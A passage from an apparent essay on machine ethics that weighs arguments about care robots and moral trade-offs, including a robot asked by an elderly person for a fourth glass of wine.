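On the other side, Awad and colleagues argue that a shortage of carers will probably lead to more care robots, which will face moral trade-offs whether or not anyone calls the robots moral. They add that people overlook relevant facts and dislike certain groups, and that some researchers hope machines could do better. They accept that a trend can be inevitable without being good, so the shortage does not justify every care robot.

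Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's advice is convincing for Corti, because a competent person is on the line and can decide. It is harder to follow when a machine is alone with someone. They use the example of an elderly person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine to show how hard it is to say what a good robot would do. Like a chatbot asked about the soup, a robot without moral reasoning will still either serve the wine or refuse, and its manufacturer will have to choose which.
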